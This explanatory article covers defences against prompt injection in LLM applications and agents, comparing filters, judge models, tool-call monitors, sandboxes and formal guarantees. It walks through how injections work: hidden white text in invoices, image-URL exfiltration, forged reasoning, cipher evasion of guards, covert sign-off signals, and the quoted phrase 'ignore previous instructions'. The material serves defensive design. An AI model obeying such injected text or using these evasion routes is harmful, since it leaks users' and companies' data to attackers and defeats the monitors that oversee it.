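# Layered defences and deterministic security layers for LLM applications: trade-offs and guarantees

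## Attacks on LLM applications and the two kinds of defence

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next and adding a piece. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and shows, stores or acts on the output. Examples include chatbots, document summarisers and office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the model also chooses actions, such as sending an email or running a command, the application is an agent. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, a structured request that gives a function's name and arguments. Ordinary code then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

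Anyone who can get text into the model's input can try to steer the model, often with just a plainly worded sentence. There are two broad kinds of defence. The first makes the model less likely to follow hostile text, or tries to catch that text in time. The second applies fixed rules outside the model, so that certain harms cannot occur even when an attacker has steered it.

### One stream of text

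Before each call to the model, the application assembles a prompt. The developer's system prompt, which sets out the task and its rules, usually comes first. The user's request follows, and then any material the request needs, such as a web page, an email or the result of an earlier tool call. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers called role tags divide the sequence into system, user, assistant and tool portions, and providers train their models to give each portion a different level of authority. The model is supposed to use text from a tool as information for its answer and never follow instructions in it.

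The model learns the ranking as a habit, and nothing in its design enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's input arrives, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as an instruction. An LLM has no equivalent because it processes all its input in the same way, to predict the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the database fix can't simply be copied because natural language has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, as SQL does.

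In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role tags affect models' internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to predict the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. Passages that the model had written as its own private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when all the text was in user tags, so style affected the scores more than the tags did. This case study used one small open model, but the team found the same pattern in others.

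Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. The team also forged passages of reasoning and inserted them into prompts. Absurd forgeries, such as one arguing that a request is fine because the user is wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

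*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of these attacks is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without an enforced separation. The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed, and it does not apply to controls outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem, "if attainable", and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

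### Injections, jailbreaks and their victims

Prompt injection is any attack that exploits this confusion. In a direct prompt injection, the user of the application writes text meant to override its instructions. The victim is usually the company that runs the application. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to promise an unauthorised refund. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the user may then be an innocent victim who does not know that an attacker's text is in the prompt.

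A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its provider or developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. Any serious harm tends to fall on people outside the conversation. Jailbreaks and injections overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only if the message imitates a higher-ranking source, such as the system prompt.

For a designer, the main difference is whose permissions the attacker gets to use. A user who attacks an assistant that holds only that user's permissions gains little, since they could have opened the same files directly. An outsider who successfully attacks it by email gains the victim's permissions. David C therefore treats prompt injection as a case of an old problem, the confused deputy, in which someone without privileges induces a privileged component to act on their behalf. Engineers can fix a classical confused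 deputy, but David C calls an LLM "inherently confusable" and argues that its owners can only reduce the risk and the impact.

### An invoice with a hidden request

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an LLM assistant that can read incoming email, query the customer database and send email, all with the permissions of the clerk using it. An attacker emails the department an ordinary-looking invoice. Below the total, in white text on a white background, the attacker has added instructions to look up the customer records and forward them to an outside address for reconciliation.

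The attack takes effect when the clerk asks the assistant to summarise the day's invoices. The application fetches the emails and adds their text, including the white letters, to the prompt. The model now has the clerk's request and the attacker's in the same input, and it produces a tool call that queries the database. Ordinary code runs the query and returns the records. The model then produces a second tool call, which emails the records out of the company. The clerk sees a summary of the invoices. The attacker needed no password or malicious program, and every component except the model worked as its developers had intended.

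Three conditions made the theft possible, and *The Framing Gap* (2026) lists them in general form: a confidential value within the model's reach, untrusted content in the prompt, and tools that act on the outside world. Willison (2025), writing about a real leak, calls much the same combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them stops this theft, but an accounts assistant needs to read invoices, look up customers and write to people to be useful.

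EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data remotely with a single crafted email, without logging in and without the victim clicking anything (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*). On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three more attack chains of this kind in the same product. Microsoft has patched all three, and the researchers who found them know of no affected customers, according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*.

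Criminals have been slower than researchers to attack AI assistants. In June 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections seen in real email tried to trick AI security tools into passing a message as harmless. By October this had begun to change. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as people, and Sublime Security, which sells email protection, described an invoice fraud aimed at email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reported that those invoices asked for around $88,000 and carried an instruction in invisible characters, inside white text one pixel high.

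### Where a defence can stand

The path from the attacker's outbox to the stolen records offers a defender nine places to intervene.

The earliest defence is training, which the model's provider controls. It helps a good deal against familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They tested OpenAI models from 2025, and most followed the command in 0–2% of attempts, though one small model did so in 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning to the command, the success rate rose to 56–70% on every model. Further training against injections has similar limits. In *The Framing Gap*, attacks on a tool-using agent still succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a published method of this type.

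The company controls the system prompt and can, with almost no effort, add a rule that the assistant must never follow instructions found in an email. In a 2025 account of its own defences, Microsoft claims only that well-designed system prompts make indirect injection less likely.

An input filter examines the invoice before its text reaches the model. The filter may be part of the application or of a gateway, a proxy between the application and the model provider. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. If it flags a text, the application has to block the prompt or take some other defensive step. Many detectors return a threat score, and the company must choose the score at which to act. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker than trained classifiers, and David C warns against them because an attacker can rephrase "ignore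 previous instructions" in endless ways. Classifiers also miss attacks, and the EchoLeak email got past the one Microsoft had in place.

If the filter lets the invoice through, the application can at least mark it as untrusted. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique does this in three ways. Delimiting puts a random marker before and after the outside text. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between all the words. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which the model can decode but looks nothing like the clerk's request. In each case, the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow orders in text marked this way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, as the experiments on role tags would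 suggest.

A judge model is another LLM that reviews what the first one proposes. The software company Red Hat recommends pairing a generator, which drafts an answer or a plan, with a critic, which approves the draft, sends it back or passes it to a person. The critic's task is narrower, and developers can tune it to be strict. In the invoice case, it might well detect that a request for a summary has turned into an export of customer records. But the critic is still a language model, so an attacker whose text reaches it can give it instructions too.

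The tool-call check is a different kind of defence because a tool call is structured data that ordinary code can inspect. A monitor is code outside the model that allows or denies every proposed tool call according to written rules, called the policy. For example, a rule might let the accounts assistant send email only to addresses inside the company. The wording of the invoice and the model's reasons for proposing the call do not affect the decision. However, this rule also prevents the assistant from replying to suppliers.

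The effectiveness of such a rule depends heavily on what it examines. *The Framing Gap* tested a guard that tried to decode outgoing text and search it for the secret. The guard failed every time against ROT13, a trivial cipher it was not prepared for. A rule about recipients avoids this problem because it doesn't need to read the message. Narrow permissions help in the same way. If the assistant's database account cannot read bank details, an attacker cannot use an invoice to extract them through that account.

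A sandbox is an isolated environment, often with no network connection, where code can do little damage. It matters when the assistant writes and runs its own programs, for example to total a column of figures. Flaws in the sandbox can weaken this isolation. Faisal writes that in one of the ReLeak chains, the researchers got around the network restrictions of Copilot's Python sandbox and sent confidential data directly to an outside server.

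The application can also ask the user for approval before it acts. Copilot in Outlook, for instance, drafts an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Our clerk, who wanted only a summary, would have good reason to be surprised by a request to send customer records to a stranger. Microsoft considers this method very effective but admits that it makes the product less convenient. It also relies on the user reading the request before approving it.

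The ninth place is output rendering, the step that displays the model's reply on the clerk's screen. An attacker can use it to steal data even if the assistant has no email tool. The hidden text instructs the model to include an image in its reply, with an address that points to the attacker's server and contains the customer data. When the clerk's browser requests that address to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker.

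### Microsoft's two definitions

Microsoft's 2025 account distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A probabilistic defence reduces the likelihood of an attack but may not prevent or detect every instance. Microsoft's example is Prompt Shields, a classifier that can still miss an attack even if it has a good record. A deterministic defence uses a design choice to guarantee that a particular attack will not succeed, even if the system contains unpredictable components such as an LLM. Other authors use "deterministic" for both weaker and stronger guarantees.

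Its example of a deterministic defence is Microsoft's response to the image trick. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could send data out of a Microsoft product in this way, the company blocked the technique itself rather than trying to recognise every prompt that might trigger it. An injection may still make the model write the image link, but the link no longer sends data out. Microsoft then took similar steps against variants, including certain untrusted links.

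The definition limits the guarantee to "a particular attack", and later attacks showed how narrow that is. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes SearchLeak, a 2026 chain against Copilot's enterprise search. It combined an injection with a timing fault in the code that cleans the output and a flaw that made Microsoft's Bing service send requests on the attacker's behalf. One of the ReLeak chains also put data into an image address, and Bing again fetched the image. A rule that stops the user's browser from contacting untrusted servers doesn't help if a trusted server makes the request instead. Another ReLeak chain had Copilot save a document containing a link with data in it, which Microsoft's own background processing later opened. The rules are still deterministic, but they protect only the routes that somebody has identified and closed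 correctly, and each new feature may add another.

### Lowering the odds and bounding the harm

Designers have responded to these facts in two ways. One is to lower the attacker's chance of success at every step, with better training, clearer prompts, filters and judges. The main advantage of this approach is that it covers many kinds of attack. Suppose the hidden text in the invoice asks only that the summary give a new bank account for a well-known supplier. The assistant makes no forbidden tool call, but the clerk reads the summary and sends the money to the wrong account. A monitor on tool calls would not stop this, whereas a filter or a well-trained model might. Imperfect layers also force attackers to experiment, and David C notes that failed tool calls in the logs can reveal an attack early.

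Its weakness is that success rates depend on the attacker. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and they infer that current defences largely memorise known attacks. A low success rate for older injections may not predict the rate for an attacker who knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

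Designers who follow the other philosophy assume that the attacker will at some point control what the model writes, and ask what damage could follow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* takes the strictest position, that nobody can enforce the separation of control from data inside the model, so it has to be enforced outside. David C likewise wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that contain no LLM, and passes on a principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. Under this rule, the accounts assistant could summarise a stranger's invoice, but could not query the database or send mail while doing so.

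That would stop the theft, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing some of the work the company bought it for, such as matching an invoice to a customer's record. Rules also protect only against harms that their writers foresaw and could express in terms a program can check. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees" but concedes that they are not available everywhere. For example, detecting injections deterministically is still an unsolved problem. The philosophies also do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of defence. Human approval limits the harm of a successful injection but provides no guarantee, because a tired clerk may approve a harmful action.

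Most deployed systems combine the two kinds of defence. Microsoft's developer guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises expecting some injections to succeed and lists ten measures of both kinds, from Prompt Shields and critic agents to short-lived permissions and human approval. The guide acknowledges that these measures add components to maintain and slow responses, and that the probabilistic layers sometimes block legitimate requests. David C suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool for systems whose owners cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

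## What a layer outside the model can and cannot guarantee

A guarantee consists of a property, an attacker and a set of assumptions. For a rule that lets the accounts assistant send email only to company addresses, the property is that the assistant never emails an outside address. The attacker is an outsider who can put any text into the model's input but cannot edit the rule or the list of company addresses. The assumptions are that all of the assistant's mail passes through the monitor and that no company mailbox forwards its messages elsewhere. Even if these assumptions hold, customer records could still leave the company through an image URL, because the property covers only email.

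Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, states claims of this kind for LLM agents and verifies them with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. In one example, an agent looks up its user's account number, then reads and summarises an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. The defence withdraws the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that withdrawing every tool an injection could call stops such leaks, whichever text the model follows. The proof applies to agents that commit to a plan before reading anything untrusted, and it assumes that each injection triggers a single call, at a time that does not depend on the secrets.

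The same defence can succeed against one attacker and fail against another. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and each approval permits one message. An injection makes the model try to send private data before the reply. The monitor blocks that message unless the data exactly matches the approved text. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, because one message with the approved text arrives either way. But if the attacker can also time the messages, they learn whether the two texts match, because the injected message arrives a step earlier than the planned reply would have.

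Dongol lists seven assumptions about the deployment, some of which are easy to violate. Displaying a reply must have no effect that the attacker can observe, so the application cannot load an image from the attacker's server. Trusted inputs must come from places where outsiders cannot write, which excludes a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers. A new session must start without anything the model retained from untrusted content, and an agent with long-term memory may violate this. Security also does not ensure that the application is useful, since a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by Dongol's definition. The designer has to check separately that the agent can finish its tasks.

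### Four meanings of "deterministic"

People who build, sell and study these layers use "deterministic" in four senses. The weakest is repeatability, meaning the same input always gets the same verdict. A keyword filter is repeatable, and so is a neural classifier with fixed weights and no random sampling.

Others mean a fixed response. A detector, which may well be a model, scores the text, and ordinary code blocks the request if the score passes the threshold.

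"Deterministic" can also describe a decision made by applying rules to structured fields. For example, a monitor can compare the recipient of a proposed email with a list of addresses, with no model involved in the decision. In its strongest sense, which Microsoft's definition uses, the word means that a security property is guaranteed to hold whatever the model outputs.

A filter can give the same result every time and still miss attacks. Suppose the company blocks every incoming email that contains the words "ignore previous instructions". An attacker writes instead that the reconciliation procedure has changed and that the customer list should now go to a new address. The filter will let this email through every time. Repeatability also helps an attacker who has a copy of the filter, because any wording that passes the copy will also pass the original. A better detector would miss fewer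 paraphrases, but fixed code that acts on its output would still repeat the detector's mistakes.

Product descriptions can blur this distinction. In *Abstract to Artifact*, an engineering guide from the data-security company Rubrik, Oza (2026) builds a filter with Nvidia's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails. A small safety model labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and fixed code refuses those labelled unsafe. Oza presents this as a move from hoping that the model behaves to "mathematically guaranteeing the connection is severed when a threat is flagged". The code guarantees that flagged prompts are refused, but it cannot guarantee that the safety model flags every attack, and Oza later concedes that nobody can guarantee a perfect block rate. An attacker may eventually find a prompt that the safety model labels safe, and the code will then pass it on.

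Rules over structured fields come closer to a guarantee, but they can still fall short. If the monitor checks the recipients of every call to the email tool, but the assistant also has a calendar tool that emails invitations, an attacker can send out the customer records in the text of an invitation even though every verdict on the email tool is correct. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the kind of proof that closes this gap. It shows that, for every sequence of actions an agent could propose, whatever the monitor lets through satisfies the written rules. The proof holds however the model behaves, provided that every relevant effect passes through the monitor and the surrounding code describes those effects correctly. Describing them correctly takes some care, because a single request to fetch a web address can produce several effects.

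### The reference monitor

The idea of checking a component's requests from outside long predates language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances used at the same time. These users could write their own programs, so Anderson had to assume that some of the programs were hostile. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks that a program's user has permission each time the program tries to use data, devices or other programs. A designer can treat an agent's tool calls the same way, as requests from a program that an attacker may have written.

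Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking. It must always be invoked, even for the operating system's own code. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a mechanism that an adversary can alter. And it must be small enough to analyse and test until people are confident it is correct. The operating systems of the time failed this last condition badly. They had more than 100,000 instructions, and so much of the code had full privileges that an attacker could look for a useful mistake almost anywhere.

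*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the conditions to ARM, a monitor for agents. ARM is the only proxy between the model and the server that runs its tools, so every tool call passes through it. It runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot change the rules or the record of where data came from. Its rules form four layers with defined behaviour. Engineers can test each layer separately, and any layer can block a call. Whether ARM meets the first condition depends on how the company installs it. If someone later gives the agent a command line with network access, the agent can bypass the proxy.

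A judge model cannot meet Anderson's third condition, since nobody knows how to analyse billions of learned parameters well enough to show that its verdicts are always correct. It may still be a valuable layer, but its value has to be shown by measurement. Anderson also warned that the monitor is only a device for containing programs and does not define what security means for a given system. Someone first has to describe the intended use, the threat and the permissions each person should have. For the accounts assistant, that includes deciding whether suppliers count as outsiders.

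### Rules about a single run

Even a monitor that meets all three conditions can enforce only certain kinds of rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which kinds for mechanisms that watch a system run and halt it before a step that would break the policy. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about later steps or what the system would have done with different inputs.

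Let σ stand for one run, meaning the sequence of steps that the system takes, and Π for the set of all runs that it can produce. A policy that this monitor can enforce has to satisfy three conditions:

- There is a test p for single runs, and the system complies with the policy exactly when p(σ) holds for every σ in Π.
- If p fails for a finite run τ, it also fails for every continuation of τ. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
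- If p fails for a run σ, it already fails for some finite beginning of σ, so there is a definite step at which the monitor can act.

Policies of this form are safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, one that allows everything until the program reads a file and one that then allows everything except sending. The accounts department could use the same design to stop the assistant from sending email outside once it has read an outside message.

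The rule works only if "send" covers every way of getting a message out, including those Schneider describes as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The ReLeak attack that relied on Microsoft's background processing used such a route.

Some reasonable requirements, such as "every supplier eventually gets an answer", are not safety properties. No finite run violates this one, because the answer could always come later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, but Schneider shows that a monitor still cannot always enforce it. If the deadline is in seconds, halting the program does not stop the clock, so the monitor cannot prevent the violation.

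Safety properties combine well. Several monitors in a row enforce all of their policies, so a team can write one small rule for recipients and another for database queries. A monitor can also enforce a stricter policy than its owner wants, and the intended policy will still hold, but the monitor will then stop some legitimate work, or in the extreme case all of it.

A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules than one that can only allow or refuse them. Suppose each payment must have a matching ledger entry. A run that ends after the payment but before the entry violates the rule, and adding the entry makes it comply, so the rule fails Schneider's second condition. A monitor can still enforce it by holding the payment until the agent writes the entry, then releasing both. *Kairos* (2026) builds on this idea for agents, because a monitor often cannot determine immediately whether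 an action is legitimate. While an action is held, the agent continues as if it had taken place, working on state that the system may later discard. If the monitor refuses the action, it must notify the agent, which would otherwise keep working as if the action had taken place.

### Secrets that show only when runs are compared

Suppose the hidden text in the invoice tells the assistant to end its next email to the supplier with "Kind regards" if a certain customer is behind on payments, and with "Best wishes" if not. Either email is harmless by itself. The email leaks information because the assistant would have written a different sign-off if the customer's record had been different, but that other run never took place. "No secret influences what an outsider sees" is therefore not a property of single runs. As Schneider explains, whether information flows from one variable to another depends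 partly on the values they take in other possible runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of requirements, called hyperproperties, that apply to a system's whole set of runs, whereas an ordinary property applies to each run separately. The best-known example is noninterference, which requires any two runs that differ only in their secrets to look the same to an outsider.

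Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, examine what this means for agents. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Write low(t) for the task and other public inputs of a run t, D(hi(t)) for the part of the private context that may affect the answer, and obs(t) for the relevant content of what the assistant discloses. The policy then requires, for any two runs t and t′:

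If low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then obs(t) = obs(t′).

Ordinary monitors, which judge one run at a time, cannot check this. Every run is consistent with itself, so every run is compliant when taken alone. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any run, and it misses every violation, however sophisticated it is.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this with nine language models as judges. Each model reviewed the scheduling assistant's actions one at a time in 30 trials. Eight never blocked a leaking run. The ninth blocked three, which is about its rate on harmless runs, where it blocked one in 30. When the researchers showed the same models both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and one, Llama-4-Maverick, flagged it in 17.

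A designer who wants to detect such leaks can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with many pairs of runs, or compare runs while the agent is in use. Because agents behave partly at random, comparisons give only statistical evidence. They can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues at first found what looked like a covert signal, but the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word whose use varied with the assistant's phrasing.

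Prevention can be simpler than detection. If the part of the assistant that writes to suppliers never receives customers' payment histories, its choice of closing cannot depend on them. The company gives up whatever use that part of the assistant could have made of the histories.

A monitor that checks one run at a time can prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on all outside email after the assistant has read customer records. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy of this kind. Taint tracking, which labels data by its origin and blocks labelled data from leaving, is less drastic, but it misses cases where the data only influences the assistant's choice of words.

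Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers anyone's meeting request with its user's availability. Its replies depend on private data, which noninterference forbids even though the user intends it. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference version that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text, and counts a leak only if the reference version could not have leaked the same distinction in the private data. An injection that obtains the user's availability does not count if a genuine meeting request could have revealed it, but one that obtains a password reset code does, because the reference version never sends the code.

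Dongol acknowledges a weakness in this standard. If an agent's normal task is to say whether a guess at a secret is right, the agent would still count as secure even if an injection made it reveal the whole secret, because for any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart. Yet the attacker would learn in one message what might otherwise have taken a very large number of guesses.

### Judging text by its meaning

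Sometimes the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for a crime or a summary containing a fraudster's bank details. To guarantee that no such text gets through, a filter outside the model would have to judge meaning without error, and two groups of researchers have proved limits on a filter's ability to do this.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with programs, which models can both read and write. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the policy permits everything or nothing. No filter can therefore recognise all malware. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and the paper acknowledges that it does not strictly apply to real machines with bounded inputs. The paper cites virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

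The paper's next argument does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the user can describe any reversible code to the model, that the model can write its answer in that code, and that the filter examines only the answer, without access to the code. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted sentence, such as "Lunch is at noon", some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that sentence. The filter cannot distinguish the innocent sentence from the coded message, so it has to forbid both. The same reasoning applies to other permitted sentences, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

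In an indirect injection, the attacker who receives the stolen data may also have chosen the code. The guard that failed against ROT13 in *The Framing Gap* is a small practical example. Real attackers have a harder task than the proof suggests. They need a code that works without knowing the answer in advance, and the model has to apply it correctly, although tools that run programs make this easier. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result does not cover filters that examine the prompt along with the answer, where the request to use a code may be visible.

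An attacker can also assemble a forbidden answer from permitted parts. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker asks in three separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Each request has innocent uses, but together the answers make a program for stealing passwords. This works only if the attacker knows how the parts fit together and the filter cannot connect the conversations. Even if a filter allows only two fixed answers, the attacker can assign 0 to one and 1 to the other, then ask for the forbidden text one bit at a time.

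Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to show that, for some models, every sufficiently fast prompt filter fails. Their proof starts with a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly between words. The attacker replaces the random bits behind those choices with an encrypted harmful request, so the finished prompt reads like any other. The encryption key is the solution to a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time even on many parallel processors.

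To solve the time-lock puzzle, the model must compute r^(2^t) modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, this takes t squarings, one after another. The attacker chose the primes and can compute the answer faster. The model recovers the hidden bits from the wording of the prompt, does the squarings, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that has to run much faster than the model cannot finish the calculation, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

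The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the extra data, and that the filter has much less computing time than the model. It also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, which the researchers admit may be contrived. A companion theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but its proof also constructs the standard for what counts as harmful text. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, but their theorems prove only that such filters fail for some possible models, and do not show that any existing product is one of them.

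Worst-case results like these do not determine how often real attackers succeed. Even if no filter recognises all malware, a particular filter may stop nearly everything criminals send. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that once looked artificial have later led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that nobody can formally analyse the existing text defences, because "harmful" text has no formal definition and the range of possible attacks has no clear limit. They also report the opposing view that a complex system of probabilistic defences may be secure enough. That may well be right for some applications, but the evidence has to be measured success rates against capable attackers, and a vendor who promises that a filter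 will never miss a harmful text is promising too much.

### Harms that rules can exclude, bound or leave open

Despite these theorems, a monitor can still block an outside address, because it does not have to decipher the message to do so. If the assistant must write to outsiders, a rule can limit how much information leaks. Suppose it may send a supplier only one of three fixed replies, or no reply at all. Each incoming email then has four possible outcomes, which can convey at most two bits of information. Extracting an arbitrary eight-digit account number, which has 100 million possible values, would take at least 14 emails, because 4^13 is about 67 million and 4^14 is about 268 million. A limit on the number of replies caps the total information that can leak.

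This calculation leaves out timing, which could carry further information. Microsoft describes a similar covert channel, in which an injection leaks a single bit by controlling whether the assistant calls a tool.

Designers can sometimes prevent harm from false text by restricting the action it would lead to, since rules work better on actions than on text. For example, a company's payment software can block payments to any account that staff have not verified independently. No rule can ensure that an assistant's summary gives a supplier's true bank account, but a clerk who reads a false summary cannot send money to the fraudster through that software.

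The table applies these distinctions to the accounts assistant. Each exclusion depends on the assumption beside it.

| Harm | What a defender can achieve | Method | Assumption or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant emails customer records to a stranger | Exclude | Allow only company recipients | The monitor covers every tool that sends messages; the assistant cannot answer suppliers |
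| The clerk's browser sends data to an attacker in an image address | Exclude | Load no images from outside servers | No trusted server fetches the address instead |
| The assistant reads bank details that its task does not require | Exclude | Give its database account no access to them | No other tool or document contains the same details |
| The company pays a fraudster's account | Exclude | Pay only accounts that staff have verified | Staff verify accounts without relying on the email or the summary, and all payments go through the software |
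| Records leave in messages to approved suppliers | Bound | Limit the records per query and the messages per day | The attacker may obtain data up to the limit |
| Secrets leak through the choice of reply | Bound | Use a few fixed replies and limit their number | Timing may convey more |
| The assistant sends phishing links to colleagues | Bound | Limit the number of messages and recipients | The messages that do go out come from a trusted sender |
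| The clerk approves a harmful action | Make rarer | Show the exact action and ask only when it matters | A tired or hurried clerk may still approve it |
| The summary contains false bank details or omits an invoice | Make rarer | Train the model, filter its input and check the summary with a judge | Some false summaries will look correct |
| The assistant writes abusive or dangerous text | Make rarer | Train the model and filter its output | Filters miss some paraphrases, codes and harmless-looking parts |

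## Choosing where the layer sits

A layer can enforce a rule only if it has the facts the rule depends on and can still prevent the action. A rule about who may receive email depends on the email tool's arguments, a rule against contacting unknown servers depends on the address of each connection, and a rule against abusive language depends on the model's text. For the accounts assistant, these facts are available in four places: on the model provider's servers, in a gateway between the application and the provider, at the boundary where ordinary code runs the tools, and in the operating system or network underneath.

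### Four positions compared

| Position | What it can inspect | What it can stop | What gets around it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's safeguards | Prompts, replies and the model's internal activations | Harmful text and familiar injections | New attacks; a switch to another provider's model | The provider |
| Gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Prompts, replies and proposed tool calls that break the policy; excessive use | Direct connections to a provider; content it cannot read; tools that run on the provider's servers | The company's security team or a vendor |
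| Tool boundary | The function's name and arguments, and the user's identity if the application supplies it | Individual actions | Tools outside the monitor; harmful text in an ordinary reply | The application's developers |
| Operating system or network | Files, processes and network addresses | Access to files and servers outside an allowed list | Permitted servers that pass data on; flaws in the sandbox | The IT department and the system's vendor |

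The provider's safeguards require the least effort from the company, but the company cannot adjust them. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, which describes a product from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Radwan and Deschamps note that built-in controls vary between providers. A company that switches models therefore also switches defences. The provider cannot know which email addresses belong to the company's suppliers.

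A monitor at the tool boundary receives the most direct evidence of the invoice theft, a call to the email tool with customer records in the body and a stranger's address in the recipient field. But each application needs its own rules, which its developers have to update whenever they add a tool. Once the monitor allows a call, it also has little control over what the tool does. If the assistant can run Python, the monitor can inspect a program before it runs but cannot always determine what it will do.

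The operating system can limit what such a program reaches. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduces Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a sandbox whose policy restricts which files and network domains an agent's code can access. A stricter mode runs the agent under its own user account, separate from the clerk's desktop and clipboard, so that logs distinguish the agent's actions from the clerk's. Microsoft also plans very small virtual machines for riskier work, because research shows that LLMs are getting better at escaping sandboxes. According to Origin, which examined MXC's source code, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool already uses the sandboxing features of macOS and Linux, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork already runs in a Linux virtual machine with a list of permitted network addresses.

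An outbound allow-list of this kind stops a program from sending customer records straight to an attacker's server, but it would not stop the theft by email, because the stolen records and the clerk's ordinary letters leave through the same company mail server.

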